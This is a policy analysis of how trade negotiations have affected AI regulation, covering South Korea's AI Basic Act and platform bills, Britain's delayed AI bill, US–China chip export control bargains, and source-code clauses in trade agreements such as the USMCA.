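Luck and Gray, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, think the Fairness Act is unlikely to discriminate against American companies in practice. Its thresholds are low, at about $6.8 million in annual platform revenue or $68 million in transactions, so it would reach many medium-sized Korean firms. Naver, a Korean company, handles nearly 63% of the country's searches. Supporters of the bill can also cite the failure of the shopping sites TMON and WeMakePrice to pay their merchants, which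 affected 56,000 sellers and 470,000 buyers and caused losses of about KRW 1.5 trillion. The bill still did not pass, even though few AI safety laws have had a comparable argument behind them.

### The threat to restore the 25% tariff

Holding back the platform bills did not secure the lower tariff. About ten weeks after the pledge, Trump threatened to raise the rate on South Korea from 15% back to 25%. On 27 January 2026, Greer, the US Trade Representative, explained the threat by saying that South Korea had not passed the law it needed for its investments, had introduced a new law on digital services, and had not done enough on farm goods.

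Korea Economic Daily's *USTR Chief Greer* interpreted the digital complaint as a reference to an amendment to South Korea's network law that makes large platforms responsible for dealing with false and manipulated information. Parliament passed the amendment in December 2025, a month after the pledge. Greer did not name the AI Basic Act, which had taken effect five days before he spoke.

A US Supreme Court ruling in February removed the legal basis for the "reciprocal" part of the threat. *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role* (Lee, 2026) reports that by August the South Korean government expected the new Section 301 tariffs to stay within the 15% ceiling.

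US objections then shifted from proposed bills to the enforcement of existing law. Ju had said that his agency could still regulate platforms under existing law, and it pursued several cases against Coupang, which has its headquarters in Seattle but does most of its business in South Korea. In July, a committee of the US House of Representatives accused the agency of a "harassment campaign". In September, a Seoul court let an inspection of the company go ahead. *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (Lee, 2026) described the dispute as a complication in the talks over where South Korea would invest.

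Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, calculated that the Korean competition regulator's average penalty on American firms from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times its average penalty on Korean firms. The ratio falls to three when cases about abuse of a dominant position are excluded. Either gap could reflect bias, but it could also arise because the American companies that come before the regulator tend to be very large, and penalties usually grow with a company's sales.

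### Why the AI law went ahead

By December 2026 the main digital laws in dispute, and the AI law, stood as follows.

| Law | Passed | American objection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | December 2024 | No prominent one | In force, with most fines deferred |
| Monopoly Regulation Act | No | Singles out companies such as Google and Amazon | On hold |
| Fairness Act | No | Breaks the November 2025 pledge | In committee |
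| Network law amendment | December 2025 | Threatens free speech and creates an "unnecessary barrier" | In force since July 2026 |

South Korea's AI law may have survived because it was too weak to be worth attacking. A company that risks a $20,000 fine has little reason to lobby Washington to have the law removed. American reactions are consistent with this explanation. The International Trade Administration describes the law as flexible and contrasts it with the "more prescriptive EU model". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called it a reference case for regulation elsewhere, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

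Even a mild law can provoke a trade dispute. American industry groups oppose the Fairness Act, although it requires little more than clear contracts and prompt payment. The network law amendment contributed to a tariff threat even though a proposed surcharge on the largest platforms was dropped before it passed. One provision of the AI law would be easy to attack because it applies only to foreign companies. It requires large ones without an office in South Korea to appoint a local representative.

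The date of enactment probably mattered more. Parliament had passed the AI law a month before Trump took office, so stopping it would have required a new law, whereas the government could stop the platform bills by doing nothing. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the AI law until January 2029, so the government had an easy way to give in. In September 2025, it refused to suspend the law's duties and offered only to hold back fines. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*, noted that the decision left open the possibility of trade tensions with the United States.

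American priorities also suggest that the AI law was not a main target. The pledge names platform rules and network fees, Greer's January complaint concerned online content, and five American business groups wrote to USTR in November 2026 about the Fairness Act and bills on delivery platforms. If Greer or the business groups had wanted to stop the AI law, they could have based a complaint on the pledge about digital services.

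The network law amendment complicates this account, because it passed after the pledge and was a main American target. It took effect on 7 July 2026 despite several objections from the US State Department, as 박 (2026) recounted in *'쿠팡 두둔' 美 공화당 의원들, 韓 정부에 개정 '정통망법' 항의 서한*. A parliamentary majority can therefore pass a law that the US government opposes if its members want it enough. This suggests that trade pressure was one of several considerations in the government's decision, and that the Monopoly Regulation Act was not quite popular enough to outweigh it.

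The AI law most likely survived because it had already been passed and the US government was concentrating on other laws. Its weakness probably helped too, by giving American companies little to complain about. Four laws are too few to separate these explanations reliably. If the AI law had still been a bill in the autumn of 2025, ministers might well have shelved it too, and a version with fines as large as the EU's would have been at greater risk.

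### Whether trade pressure explains the grace period

The delay in fines is the part of the AI law's history that most resembles a concession. Min quoted ministry documents describing its intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The delay mainly benefits the companies the law covers, many of them American.

No public American demand for this delay is known, though the timing is consistent with one. The ministry announced the idea on 8 September 2025, during the tariff talks and in the same month that Ju blamed those talks for the difficulty with the platform bill. It confirmed a grace period of at least a year on 12 November, a day before the White House published the trade terms. That one-day gap means little, because the ministry had already announced the grace period in September.

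The grace period had strong domestic causes. The ministry had promised draft rules by the end of June 2025 but was ten weeks late, which left companies little time to prepare. In a December survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready. Lee's Stimson Center paper attributes the grace period to requests from business and to the delays already facing the EU's law. There is no written concession on the AI law, and no official seems to have said about it what Ju said about the platform bill.

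South Korea would very probably have held back its fines even without the tariff dispute. American pressure could have weakened South Korea's law indirectly, if it delayed the EU's law and South Korea then copied the EU. But this probably contributed little, because late standards and European lobbying were enough to explain the EU's delay.

The more important decision is due in January 2027, when the first year ends. In early December, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period because officials had not settled the detailed criteria (김, 2026, *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*). In October, another business federation had asked for 19 changes to the law, including that it stop treating AI a company uses only internally like a service for customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). Domestic business pressure would therefore be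 enough to explain an extension, even without American pressure.

Parliament is considering bills that would tighten the law as well as bills that would relax it. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills in the six weeks to 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would relax labelling rules, for instance when AI has only corrected the colours in a picture. The safety bills could test the argument about timing, because they would have to pass while the trade pledge is in force.

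The Fairness Act was still in committee in November 2026, and the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections had given its supporters little more hope. Lee Hwang, a law professor at Korea University, pointed out that American criticism of Korean platform bills began under President Biden, and he expected the pressure to change in degree at most (심 and 김, 2026, *美 민주 의회 탈환에도 플랫폼법 돌파구 불투명…"자국 기업 보호 초당적"*). Koreans also still disagree about the bill. 이데일리's *美 압박에 플랫폼 정책 표류…공정위 쿠팡 제재 시험대* (2026) described the bill in July as long stalled.

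Later in November the White House argued that fining Coupang broke South Korea's promise to treat American companies fairly. The newspaper 이데일리 reported that Washington was using Section 301 to press Seoul over its digital rules. The promise appears in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), which is already an exhibit in a USTR file on Coupang. A government that signs a vague promise about digital services therefore gives its trading partner a text to cite against later laws and fines, possibly including those on AI.

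### Britain's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July, the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out plans for the parliamentary session, but did not list an AI bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

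The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had meant to publish the AI bill before Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer. Its Labour sources said the government wanted to align itself with the Trump administration, and that ministers feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

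In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The domestic reason was obvious, since the House of Lords had spent months fighting the government over whether AI developers could train on artists' work without permission. But a broader bill takes longer to write and attracts more opposition, so it would also have suited a minister who wanted to delay the safety duties.

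The clearest British case of trade linkage is the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power that Britain and the United States signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025. Under its terms, the memorandum would operate only if there was substantive progress on the wider trade deal the two countries had reached in May. The United States suspended the memorandum in December 2025. Press reports attributed the suspension to American frustration with British food standards and other trade barriers, including the digital services tax that Britain had kept.

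American officials held back cooperation on technology to get changes in unrelated rules, and the condition was in writing. But the reported demands did not include dropping the AI bill, and there was no bill yet for the officials to object to. The memorandum also covered joint work between the two countries' AI testing institutes, so a dispute about food and tax could have delayed some safety research.

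A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, by which time Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

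There is a reasonable case for this order. Most leading developers are American, and Britain is a modest part of their market, so a common standard would achieve more than a British one. Shared rules would also make it harder for Washington to accuse Britain of singling out American companies. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, would have to agree. Trump opposes robust regulation, so a compact that the White House would sign might be very general, and waiting for it could delay the British bill for years.

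### What would prove that trade stopped the bill

Taken together, the British evidence looks suggestive, so it helps to separate what people have put on record from what observers must infer.

| Event | On record | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| First delay, early 2025 | Unnamed Labour sources cited a wish to align with Washington | Ministers feared tariffs |
| Second delay, June 2025 | Kyle wanted a broader bill with copyright in it | The broader bill was an excuse |
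| Suspension of the technology deal, December 2025 | Washington wanted progress on trade | Ministers held back the AI bill to revive the deal |
| Compact before bill, late 2026 | Burnham wants international principles first | Burnham wants to avoid a dispute with Trump |

The first row is the strongest, but a wish to align with Washington does not by itself show a link to trade. A government might copy American policy for reasons that don't involve tariffs, such as agreeing with the policy, wanting American companies to build data centres, or needing goodwill on defence. The Guardian's February report also came before any of Trump's new tariffs on British goods took effect, although ministers could see them coming.

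Britain kept its digital services tax and its Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful content on platforms, despite open American complaints about both. It therefore seems unlikely to have sacrificed an AI bill that Washington had not publicly asked it to drop. But the tax and the Act were already law, so repealing either would have been a visible concession, while ministers could shelve the AI bill without announcing anything. The Korean government treated its own laws in much the same way.

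There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the wish to stay close to Washington contributed to the first British delay. The chance that ministers gave up the bill as part of a specific tariff bargain is much lower, perhaps one in ten. Both estimates rest mostly on unnamed sources and the order of events, and a single credible memoir could change either.

Better evidence may take a long time to appear. The UK government normally keeps cabinet papers closed for 20 years, and it can refuse freedom of information requests about unfinished policy or relations with other countries. Even the papers might not settle the matter, because a civil servant who knows that the trade department will object may never write the proposal down. South Korea's platform bill is easier to judge only because lawmakers had published a text and a regulator chose to speak frankly.

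Outsiders also cannot measure how much Britain gave up, because nobody knows what the bill would have required. It might have been as mild as South Korea's law, or forced developers to let the AI Security Institute test every major model before release. If ministers had published even a rough draft in 2024, the public could compare it with whatever the government eventually introduces and ask why particular duties were dropped.

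## AI chip export controls in US–China trade talks

In November 2025 the United States suspended an export control for a year, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. This is the best-documented exchange of a technology restriction for a trade concession.

Export controls limit whom American companies may sell chips to, but unlike AI safety obligations, they require nothing of the developers who train models. They still restrict advanced AI more directly than most safety laws do, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The US and China have also discussed chip controls alongside tariffs, so the talks show how a government treats a security rule when it could gain something by relaxing it.

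The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company must apply to BIS for a licence to sell a controlled chip to China. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless it sees a strong reason to approve it.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within American limits on chip sales to China. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. China had meanwhile responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers were running short of magnets. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June, and China agreed to release more supplies.

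American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the chips were part of the bargain. In June, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress that Washington was not exchanging chips for rare earths. In July, he described the H20 as a "negotiating chip" in the Geneva and London talks, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". The July statements are more believable because they helped critics. Still, both men may have been presenting a decision that owed a lot to Nvidia's lobbying as if it were strategy.

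In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned whether the deal was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The deal also did nothing for security, because the payments don't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military.

### The 2025 truce and the affiliates rule

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. A listed company could often avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, in total, by listed companies. The rule would cover a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

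Nine days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in South Korea at the end of October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the new controls, license exports of rare earths and several other minerals, and buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of the year. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year. The law firm Wiley, in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes the rule's suspension as "in return for" China's delay of its controls.

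The agency that wrote the rule seems to have had little say in suspending it. ArentFox Schiff (2025), another law firm, pointed out that Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview. In its official notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not claim that the affiliates had become less of a risk. It expected to receive 245 fewer licence applications over the year, a figure that leaves out any sales companies would have abandoned under the rule without applying.

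Under the notice, the rule would have taken effect again automatically on 10 November 2026. But BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports. China extended its own suspensions to the same date, including the one on measures against 27 American firms, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

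Short suspensions partly solve the assurance problem that Cebul and colleagues described. Each government can restore its own measure if the other breaks the deal, so neither has to rely on trust alone. But the security rule comes up for negotiation again every time the truce is about to expire.

### Permission to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. AMD could sell its comparable MI325X on the same terms. BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

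Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States.

The testing requirement probably helps the government collect its fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington introduced a tariff at the same time on chips that meet the same performance thresholds. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so those bound for China enter the United States for testing, and the government can then charge an import tariff instead of taxing an export.

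By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the transfer of 879,868 of these chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). If all of them sold for an illustrative $30,000 each, a 25% charge would raise about $6.6 billion. But Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited, and by November it had stopped them.

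The administration gave two main reasons for allowing the sales. The first was that they would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, as Trump said of the policy, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The second was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei will find it harder to win customers. Lutnick had said the aim of selling the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

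Critics say Washington exchanged security for trade. In July 2025 a group of security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to stop the H20 sales. They argued that the chip was very good at running AI models, even if less suited to training them. The H200 approvals gave critics more evidence, because they included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies that the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

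The dependence argument works only if Chinese companies keep buying American chips. On the day BIS released the policy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. If Beijing is determined to replace American chips, it can use them to fill a temporary shortage without becoming dependent on them. China's reluctance also weakens the claim that the H200 was a concession to it, because a government rarely bargains for something it then discourages its companies from using.

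### The new controls of November 2026

Washington tightened the controls despite the truce. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres abroad, where the ban on selling them to China did not apply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

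A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 570 of the most powerful chips that the January policy allows. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The truce expires five weeks before that deadline, so Beijing could ask for lenient licensing as part of an extension.

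The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to it. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Presidents rarely suggest that diplomacy may have softened enforcement. But the account is second-hand, and the Commerce and Justice departments gave a different one, saying that investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. BIS said in its press release on the new rule (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which suggests that the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department with the subject.

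China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry nevertheless extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. China, which produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, had banned sales of these minerals to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls. Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University, told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

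The table applies the four questions to each relaxation.

| Relaxation | Did China demand a change? | Did a change follow the demand? | Was there a sufficient domestic cause? | Is there a written concession or testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales resumed, July 2025 | In general terms | Yes | Possibly, Nvidia's lobbying | Yes, from Lutnick and Bessent |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | Yes | Yes, within six weeks | None evident | Yes, in the published terms |
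| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | In general terms | Yes | Probably, revenue and lobbying | None known; absent from the truce terms |
| Late action on Megaspeed | None known | Does not arise | Possibly, a continuing investigation | Trump's suggestion about Lutnick |

Trade bargaining almost certainly caused the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and it was probably the main cause of the H20 reversal. The cause of the H200 decision is much less clear. A wish to keep relations with China calm may have made the decision easier, but the fee and Nvidia's lobbying could have been enough without it.

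### China's proposed controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies could need permission to export models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents designed for settings such as national defence.

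The draft leaves large gaps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that it covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already released openly. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final list appears.

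China's commerce ministry gave safety reasons for the controls, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. It mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. It also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The safety concern may be real, but the same draft restricts solar technology and gene therapies, so protecting Chinese industry was very likely a motive too.

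Beijing could later offer to suspend these controls, as it did with rare earths. It would probably win smaller concessions this time, because American developers already have the strongest models, whereas manufacturers had no quick substitute for Chinese magnets.

Trump and Xi extended the truce and agreed to discuss tariff cuts at their September 2026 summit in Washington, which also produced plans for communication on AI, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The two countries have since set up a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. If the truce collapses, either side could stop using the channel in protest, much as Washington suspended its technology agreement with Britain over food standards and tax.

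### American pressure on European equipment makers

The United States is also pressing its allies to adopt stricter export controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands already limits ASML's sales to China because of earlier American pressure. According to Elvis Nilsson's *USA hotar EU-handeln igen* (2026), the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would have the administration threaten to withhold American exports from allies whose chip technology could end up in China.

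Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told his parliament that Washington could not dictate terms to the Netherlands. On 30 November the EU's other trade ministers supported him in principle but thought it too early to discuss how the EU would respond if Congress went ahead. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that partners should agree on such measures together.

Greer told the ministers that the matter was up to Congress. This is Putnam's point about negotiators who are constrained at home. Congress's authority over the matter makes the demand harder to bargain away, and if the bill passes, a president could not simply suspend it in exchange for soybean purchases. Another bill would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, which would limit the kind of discretion that made the H200 decision possible.

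### Rules that change by notice

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule took effect eleven days after Bessent announced it. The EU took eight months to delay its high-risk AI duties, which required votes by both Parliament and the member governments. BIS could move quickly because American export control law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. It used the same exemption for its H200 rule.

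BIS can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled chip exports worldwide and also covered the weights of some advanced models. The control on weights made it closer to a safety measure than the other chip controls. In May 2025, after protests from companies and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

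Chip controls are a poor guide to how safety duties written in statute would fare in trade talks, partly because changing a statute requires a vote. China is also the target of the controls, so it asks for relief from them in any negotiation, whereas a testing duty applies to every developer above a threshold. American chip sellers wanted the controls relaxed, while some of the developers that a safety law would cover now want binding rules. And if Bessent's description of the H20 ban is right, Washington may have kept the ban partly to trade it away, and few governments would write an AI testing law for that purpose.

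Chip export controls are more like the parts of an AI safety law that officials can change themselves. South Korea's science ministry announced its pause on AI fines without a vote in parliament, and the European Commission could investigate fewer model developers or raise the computing threshold without a new law.

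## What trade agreements say about source code, algorithms and AI oversight

A government can also give up part of its AI oversight in advance by signing a trade agreement that does not mention AI. If the agreement bans officials from demanding the source code (the instructions programmers write) of foreign software, the ban covers AI software too. It also covers any inspection powers that parliament creates later.

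American negotiators wanted the ban largely because of China. Some countries require companies to give access to their source code as a condition of doing business there, and USTR treated this as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer in China, according to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact finding investigation*. A company that shows its code to a ministry may later find a local competitor using it. The best-known clauses date from 2016 to 2020, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so their drafters were probably not thinking about inspectors checking whether a model is dangerous.

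### Article 19.16, clause by clause

The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020, has the most influential rule on source code. The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) reproduces the chapter. The first paragraph of Article 19.16 bars members from requiring the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software owned by a person of another member, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The ban applies when the transfer or access is a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, or a product that contains it.

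The article protects only foreign owners, so Mexico may not demand OpenAI's code as a condition of sale, but an American regulator may. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* warns that the article could impede AI regulation in all three countries. That seems overstated for the United States, since most leading developers are American. The article bans demands for "access" as well as "transfer", so a government could not avoid the ban by having inspectors read the code at the company's office.

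The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". That could include the method a program uses to rank job applicants. But the article protects an algorithm only if the source code expresses it, which matters for AI models.

The second paragraph makes an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve its code or algorithm and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The regulator must protect the code against unauthorised disclosure, and a footnote preserves its status as a trade secret.

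The main disagreement is about the word "specific". A regulator could argue that examining one named model before release is a specific examination, even if the law requires one for every powerful model. "Inspection" and "examination" also describe routine supervision, such as a bank examiner's visits. A developer could answer that the first paragraph forbids demands that apply to every product, and that the regulator's reading would leave almost nothing covered by the ban. Both readings are reasonable. The regulator's seems slightly better for a law under which officials examine models one at a time, and worse for a law that requires every developer to upload its code automatically.

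The exception also provides for disclosure "to the regulatory body", and outside auditors are not regulatory bodies. A law that relies on private evaluators would be legally safer if the regulator appointed them to act on its behalf.

### The Pacific, Japanese and British versions

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain joined in 2024, contains an older and narrower ban. Its Article 14.17 covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. It has no exception for investigations, perhaps because its drafters thought an investigator's request was not a condition of sale.

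Article 17 of the 2019 US–Japan digital trade agreement repeats the USMCA's ban and exception almost word for word. Unlike the USMCA, the agreement has no procedure for taking a dispute to a panel, so the two governments would have to handle any disagreement about the meaning of "specific" through diplomacy.

The 2020 EU–UK agreement is stricter than all of these in one respect, because Article 207 bans any requirement to hand over or give access to source code, even when this is not a condition of sale. But its exceptions are broader, covering courts, competition authorities, and regulators acting under laws on "public safety with regard to users online". A law on chatbots would probably qualify, but a law on AI that controls factory machinery might not. General safety exceptions also apply, and the article confirms this for certification procedures.

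### A demand for weights, code and test results

Suppose a country requires every developer above a computing threshold to give the regulator its model's weights, training code and safety test results before release. One of these developers comes from a country that has signed the relevant agreement. A year later, the developer's model contributes to a serious accident, and the regulator asks for all three again.

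None of the four agreements protects test results, because a record of how a model behaved is neither source code nor an algorithm. These clauses also don't stop a government from requiring that officials be allowed to question a model through its normal interface, which is how most current safety testing works.

Weights are harder to classify. Nobody writes them or can read them as instructions, so they fit the term "source code" poorly. A developer might argue that weights and the program that runs them together form a sequence of steps, and therefore an algorithm. But weights usually sit in a separate file, so the source code does not express them. The regulator has the better argument, though the question is unsettled enough that ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review.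 The tracker found no published government proposal for one.

Training code is source code, but the USMCA and the CPTPP protect code only when access to it is a condition for selling "that software" or a product containing it. The developer is selling the trained model, which does not normally contain the code that trained it. On a literal reading, a regulator could therefore demand the training code before the model is released. A panel might reject that reading as a technicality, since the clause is meant to protect trade secrets, and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable ones.

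After the accident, the regulator is in a much stronger position under all four texts. It is investigating one model for a stated reason, and it can ask for the code without making disclosure a condition of sale.

| Agreement | Weights before release | Training code before release | Test results before release | All three after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 | Probably allowed | Disputed for mass-market software, otherwise allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, without an express exception |
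| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Probably allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
| US–Japan, Article 17 | Probably allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Probably allowed | Allowed only under an exception, such as online safety | Allowed | Allowed for courts; regulators need an exception for the code |

These entries are readings of the texts, because no panel seems to have ruled on any of the clauses.

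### The American retreat of 2023 and the return

The CPTPP and USMCA clauses were for a time the most detailed proposals in digital trade talks among a group of WTO members, according to *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO's Digital Trade Negotiations*. In October 2023 the Biden administration stopped supporting rules on source code, cross-border data flows and data localisation in those talks. USTR said it wanted to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. Business groups and senators from both parties objected that the United States was abandoning its own exporters.

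In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a text that about 80 WTO members supported. It covers electronic signatures and customs duties on digital transmissions, among other matters, but does not bar governments from requiring access to source code. The United States did not endorse it, partly because it considered the security exception too weak. Members can add the text to the WTO's rules only by consensus, and India was among those that objected in early 2025.

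Under Trump, the United States has gone back to demanding source-code bans, this time country by country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of Reciprocal Trade Agreements Examined in Annual Trade Barrier Report* (2026) counted nine signed Agreements on Reciprocal Trade by spring 2026, and Jordan later became the tenth partner. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for American technology companies, shows that all ten texts contain a source-code clause. USTR told Congress in March 2026 that it would continue the programme, according to *USTR Releases the President's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda* (2026).

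### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

These agreements exchange lower American tariffs for a long list of promises, most of which bind only the other country. The table covers the nine that *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) examined.

| Partner | Digital services taxes | Digital rules that discriminate against US services or products | Demands for source code | New digital agreements with other countries | Legal status |
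|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | None that discriminate | Banned; footnote keeps a right to regulate | Banned, with six exceptions | Must consult Washington if essential US interests are at risk | Signed October 2025, never ratified; minister called it void in March 2026 |
| Cambodia | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for specific investigations | Must consult, as Malaysia must | Signed October 2025, not ratified in early 2026 |
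| Indonesia | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for investigations and procurement | Must "communicate" with Washington | Signed February 2026, not ratified soon afterwards |
| Bangladesh | None that discriminate | Banned for digital products only | Involuntary access banned; exceptions for contracts, investigations and procurement | US may end the deal and restore its tariff if talks fail | Signed by spring 2026 |
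| Guatemala | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for investigations | US may end the deal and restore its tariff | Signed by spring 2026 |
| Taiwan | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for investigations | Same penalty, for deals with countries such as China | Signed by spring 2026 |
| Argentina, Ecuador | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for investigations and procurement | No promise | Signed by spring 2026 |
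| El Salvador | None that discriminate | Banned | Banned, except for investigations | No promise | Signed by spring 2026 |

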